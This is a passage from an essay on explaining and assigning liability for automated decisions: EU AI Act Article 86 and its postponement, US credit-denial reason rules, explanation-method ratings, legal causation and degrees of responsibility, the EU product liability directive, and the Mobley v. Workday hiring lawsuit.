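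artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. That July, the EU amended the Act through an omnibus law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The law firm Cooley lists credit among the uses that benefit. The general starting date didn't change, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* both confirm.

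Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the omnibus postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rule that classifies a system as high-risk. The most natural reading is that Article 86 is in force but covers almost no decisions until December 2027.

A refused applicant could plausibly reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already names the uses, so the classification rule isn't needed to identify them. Even if that is right, Article 111(2), as amended, applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the high-risk rules take effect. A lender that installs a model before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. It is unclear whether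 routine retraining would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

### Whether Article 86 covers credit scoring

Credit scoring is on the Annex III list, but Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the right. Górski concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers it. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, also accepts that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does.

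Górski's conclusion is right for an ordinary consumer loan but too broad for credit in general. The directive doesn't cover mortgages, for example. If a loan officer takes a real part in refusing a mortgage, the GDPR right may not apply either, so Article 86 could apply instead. The phrase "to the extent that" also leaves room for Article 86 to add whatever the other laws omit.

BEUC wants official guidelines that interpret Article 86 in line with the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, since both concern a right to an explanation and use the word "meaningful". It argues that an explanation should enable people to recognise breaches of the AI Act and complain to the responsible authority. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they think they owe no explanation.

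Unrequested explanations would help people who don't know that a system scored them. But some of the breaches BEUC has in mind, such as biased data or poor validation, can't be detected from a single case. Even a good letter about our applicant's savings wouldn't show that the lender had never tested its model on renters.

The GDPR right may change too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Parliament and Council were still negotiating amendments to the GDPR from the same legislative package as the omnibus.

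### American and British rules

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways for a lender to identify the principal reasons for denying credit under a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

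These are effectively feature scores, and they have the same limitation. The thrifty applicant, with an income of 30 and savings of 20, gets 30 points for income and 40 for savings, a total of 70. Someone with ordinary savings habits who just reaches 80 gets 40 points for each. Compared with that person, the thrifty applicant is 10 points short on income and not short on savings. The letter would therefore give income as the reason, although 5 more in savings would also have been enough.

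The commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so the letter can give the reason as just "income". That would hardly satisfy the European standard. But American applicants get reasons without having to prove that the decision was fully automated, and a duty to give a short list of reasons is easier to enforce than a duty to describe "logic".

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders can't justify vague reasons by pointing to a model's complexity, or pick the closest item on a sample form if it isn't the real reason. The circulars interpret duties set by the Act and the regulation, which would still apply if the circulars were withdrawn.

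The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22C to its version of the GDPR, which requires organisations that make significant decisions solely by automated means to give people information about those decisions and let them comment, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. "Information about" a decision could mean much less than an explanation of the procedure actually applied. The EU judgment doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

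### Matching methods to legal duties

Companies that must explain a complex model still need to choose an explanation method. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to rank the options. They collected 30 surveys covering over 100 methods and kept the methods that at least ten of the surveys cited. A legal expert on the team then worked out who is owed each explanation under the AI Act, what it must cover, and whether it is due before or after the decision.

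The team linked the two lists through properties such as faithfulness, robustness and complexity. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property. For each legal duty, they then combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1, according to whether the duty makes each property mandatory, partly required or optional. The table gives some of their ratings for SHAP, LIME and DiCE, a program that finds counterfactual explanations.

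| Method | Names only inputs that matter | Leaves out only inputs that don't matter | Stays stable under small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The ratings are relative judgments. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers revised each one after reviewing the literature. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance.

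Even as a rough guide, the table rates SHAP too highly. The applicant with average savings received a score of 0 for an input that mattered a lot, and the conditional version of SHAP gave −20 to an input the lender ignored. Sovrano and colleagues give the highest ratings only to exact SHAP values, but the values in both examples are exact. The errors come from reading the scores as a list of the data the lender used, and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment requires a company to provide such a list.

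DiCE's low rating for stability is harder to interpret. The program starts its search at random, so it may suggest saving more to one applicant and earning more to a nearly identical one. Both suggestions can be correct, but the difference is a problem if one change is easy and the other hard. A lender could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which kinds of change to report.

Sovrano and colleagues adopt a definition of explaining as answering questions in a way that helps someone understand, and they note that legal explanations may cover more than causes. They also think the law often allows an explanation written for an average customer instead of a particular one. This makes compliance cheaper but won't help someone whose case is unusual.

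### What supervisors need

The list of other people's scores that CK didn't get would be very useful to an authority. Suppose our lender claims to add income to twice savings, and the authority has two real results: an applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 20 scored 80, and so did one with an income of 30 and savings of 25. If the rule is a weighted sum with weights a and b, then

40a + 20b = 80 and 30a + 25b = 80

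The only solution is a = 1 and b = 2, so the lender's claim is consistent with its results. The same calculation explains why companies don't want customers to have such lists.

If every past applicant saved exactly half their income, the authority can't tell from the results whether the model computes I + 2S or 2I, where I is income and S is savings, no matter how many results it has. It would have to run the model on applicants who save a different share of their income, so it needs access to the model as well as its past results.

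The law gives supervisors much of this. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of secrecy. Górski notes that the AI Act lets market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, see a system's source code. The European Parliament and Council also empowered the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, to order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. Companies that send it incorrect or misleading information face fines. This power covers only the systems the Office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Cooley notes that national authorities keep the main responsibility for financial institutions.

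Supervisors also need figures about groups, which individual letters don't contain. Finding out whether a model disadvantages an ethnic minority requires knowing which applicants belong to it, and data protection law restricts the use of such data. The omnibus lets both developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't require users, or developers of systems that aren't high-risk, to look for bias. Anti-discrimination bodies can go through the market surveillance authority to obtain documentation kept under the Act, but it won't include bias test results if nobody ran a test.

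Much of the documentation that would help them isn't compulsory yet. Developers of high-risk systems will have to record each system's design, logic, parameters and performance, and write instructions for interpreting its outputs. The omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 for credit scoring.

An authority can sometimes detect a false explanation without the formula. In CK's case, it could have compared the profile that the phone operator received with the one the company showed her. The first implied that she could not pay €10 a month, which conflicts with the very good credit shown in the second.

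## How causation is proved when an automated decision does harm

A refused applicant may also want compensation for the resulting losses. Suppose our applicant needed the loan to buy a van and lost a delivery contract worth 5,000 without it. The lender explains that the score was low because a clerk typed savings of 15 instead of 25. To win damages, the applicant must also prove that the clerk's mistake made them lose the contract. If the delivery firm had already gone bankrupt, the mistake caused the refusal but not the loss.

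This second causal claim has to be about somebody's act or a defect in a product. Low savings are a model-level cause of the refusal, but they are not an act or defect that someone can be sued over.

### When two mistakes are each enough

Lawyers in Britain, the Commonwealth and the United States usually divide causation into two parts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. The first is cause in fact, for which courts mainly use the but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. The second is proximate cause, which concerns whether the connection between the action and the harm is close enough for liability. Proximate cause has no clear definition, but courts may ask whether the harm was foreseeable or a coincidence.

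The second part matters when a person acts on a program's output. A person's later act can break the chain between an earlier act and the harm, but usually only if the person acted intentionally or recklessly. So a vendor that supplies a faulty score probably can't escape liability just because a loan officer carelessly relied on it.

The but-for test fails when each of several faults would have been enough to cause the harm, as it did for the applicant with two grounds for refusal. Suppose the clerk typed the wrong savings figure, a credit agency wrongly reported a default, and the lender refuses anyone with either problem. The clerk's employer and the agency could each say that their own mistake made no difference, which would leave the applicant with nothing. Courts reject this defence and hold both liable. If one fault takes effect first and prevents the other from operating, courts hold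 only the party responsible for the first fault liable.

Courts are less consistent about failures to act, which are common in AI cases. Suppose a developer fails to warn a doctor that its pneumonia model underestimates the risk to asthmatic patients, and the doctor never reads warnings. Care by just one of them would not have prevented the harm, because the doctor would not have read a warning and there was none to read. The encyclopedia reports that courts mostly hold neither party liable in such cases. A patient may therefore be worse off when both parties are careless than when only one is, which seems hard to defend.

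### Degrees of responsibility

The Halpern–Pearl definition of actual cause handles such cases by asking whether the outcome would depend on an act if some other facts were different. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. An act that isn't a cause has a responsibility of zero. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive and has a responsibility of 1.

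The clerk's mistake and the agency's mistake each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the decision would depend on either one only if the other were removed. But if the lender's program checks for defaults first and stops at the first failure, the agency's mistake gets 1 and the clerk's gets 0. This matches how courts treat a fault that takes effect first, so the order of a program's checks can determine who pays.

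These numbers aren't shares of the damages, because they can add up to more than 1. In the 6–5 election, the six winning voters have a total responsibility of 6. Courts often hold each party liable for the whole loss, but when they divide it, they sometimes consider the strength of the causal connection.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, using what a person believed before acting. A person's blame is their average responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how probable they thought each one was. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets and nobody knows which. The shooter with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10.

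A developer that never checked how its model treats asthmatic patients may have thought there was almost no risk, which would make its blame almost zero. Chockler and Halpern point out that a lawyer could argue for judging blame by what the person should have known instead. That seems the right standard here, because otherwise developers could reduce their blame by not testing their models.

### Product liability from December 2026

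The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the previous directive still covers older ones. An older AI system may come under the new directive if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it.

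People who claim compensation still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive lets someone with a plausible claim ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form.

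The directive also lets courts presume some of what a claimant would otherwise have to prove:

| What the court finds | What it then presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
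| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Its liability is not reduced when someone else, such as a careless doctor, also contributed to the damage.

None of this helps our applicant recover the 5,000. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data files. Under its recitals, purely economic loss and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves, though people can still claim for them under other laws.

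A separate AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have helped more. A Council of the EU document describes it as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

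### Who has to explain after a presumption

Suppose a defective program sends 100 asthmatic patients with pneumonia home, and 20 of them die. With intensive care, only 5 of the 100 would have died. If intensive care wouldn't have killed anyone who survived at home, the program caused 15 of the 20 deaths, but nobody can tell which 15.

Each of the 20 families can show a 75% chance that the program caused the death. The European Union notes that national law often requires a high degree of probability. A court that required 90% would reject all 20 claims, 15 of them wrongly. If the court instead presumed that the program caused each death, all 20 claims would succeed unless the developer could show which patients would have died anyway, so at most 5 would succeed wrongly.

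Because of the presumption, the families don't have to explain how the program works. Under the recitals, people who sue over an AI system also don't need to describe its specific characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult. The developer now has to explain what caused the harm if it wants to avoid paying, which is reasonable because it has better access to the evidence.

But the developer needs evidence about the patient's chances as well as about the program. Feature scores may show why the program sent someone home, but not whether that person would have survived in hospital. If the developer has no evidence of that, it pays and the cause remains unknown. Presumptions therefore work better for compensating victims than for finding out what went wrong, though they give developers a financial reason to investigate.

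### Whether race was the cause

Discrimination cases often depend on a causal question too. Phenomenal World (2019) quotes an American decision, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

Researchers test for discrimination with audits, for example by sending employers matching applications under names that suggest different races. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that many people consider such studies the gold standard for detecting it. When a program makes the decision, an auditor can change one entry in an application and run the program again.

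It isn't always clear which résumé entry an auditor should change to test a hiring program for racial bias. Derek Mobley, who is suing the hiring software company Workday, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, on his résumé. The plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race. An auditor who changes only his name might find no effect, even if the program marks down Morehouse graduates. Replacing Morehouse with another college changes his education as well as the signal about his race.

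Critics of this kind of test have mostly objected that nobody can change a person's race while leaving everything else the same. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) objects more fundamentally that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an action, as "cruel" does. On her view, a counterfactual can't identify discrimination without an account of the social practices that make up racial categories and a moral theory of what is fair given those categories.

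Researchers cannot change a person's race, so they usually study the effect of perceived race instead, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe. An audit can change a recruiter's belief about an applicant's race without changing the applicant. This approach works less well for a program that penalises certain colleges without classifying anyone by race.

I think audits are still useful. If changing only the name turns a rejection into an interview, the employer has a lot to explain. But Kohler-Hausmann is right that an experiment can't settle the legal and moral question of whether penalising Morehouse graduates counts as penalising people for their race.

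### *Mobley v. Workday*

Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's AI tools and was rejected each time. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that the judge rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact, which concern whether a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. Disparate impact claims don't require imagining Mobley as a member of another race, but the plaintiffs still have to connect the practice to the harm.

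The plaintiffs suing Workday have already had trouble explaining how its software discriminates. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, because the plaintiffs had alleged no facts about how Workday's products disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. They then amended the complaint to say that the tools used information such as career gaps and medical leave. Applicants can't easily describe such a mechanism before seeing the software.

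In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring their claims as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants report the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not turned on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had.

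The court hasn't ruled on these arguments and will hear them on 9 March 2027. The comparison between employers is weaker than it looks because most applications fail whether or not AI is involved. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received over 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications.

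A better test would compare older and younger applicants. Suppose 5% of older applicants and 9% of younger ones get offers from employers that turn a feature on, compared with 8% and 9% from employers that leave it off. That would suggest the feature harms older applicants, although the two groups of employers may differ in other ways. This comparison requires applicants' ages, which Workday says are missing from the lawsuit's data. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert therefore didn't analyse age, and also declined to give an opinion on causation.

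Workday's argument that employers make the decisions depends on how recruiters use its tools. The ranking may matter little if recruiters read every application, but if they read only the top 50 of 1,000, it determines which applicants they consider.

### Reconstructing a decision

The organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the records it needs. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot describes decisions that pass through models, data sources and software belonging to several companies. Firms often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, settings or thresholds. Vendors also update and replace their models, so a later test may not reproduce the original decision.

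Missing records can make even the but-for test impossible to apply. Suppose the lender's log shows our applicant's income of 30, the mistyped savings of 15 and a refusal. Around that time, the vendor reduced the weight on savings from 2 to 1.5, and nobody recorded which version was running. With the correct savings of 25, the applicant would have scored 80 and got the loan under the old version, but scored 67.5 and been refused under the new one. The clerk's mistake therefore caused the refusal only if the old version was running. The original score would have shown which version was used, because it was 60 under the old one and 52.5 under the new one, but the log doesn't include it.

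The product liability directive only partly solves this problem. Courts can order defendants to disclose the evidence they have, but the directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, such as a model provider that nobody has sued. A product is presumed defective if it lacks legally required logging, but the AI Act's logging requirements for high-risk systems have been postponed, until August 2028 for some systems, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

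Until the requirements apply, companies that use other firms' models may have to secure these records by contract. They would need to keep the records for a long time, because people can bring product liability claims up to ten years after a product reaches the market, or up to 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.
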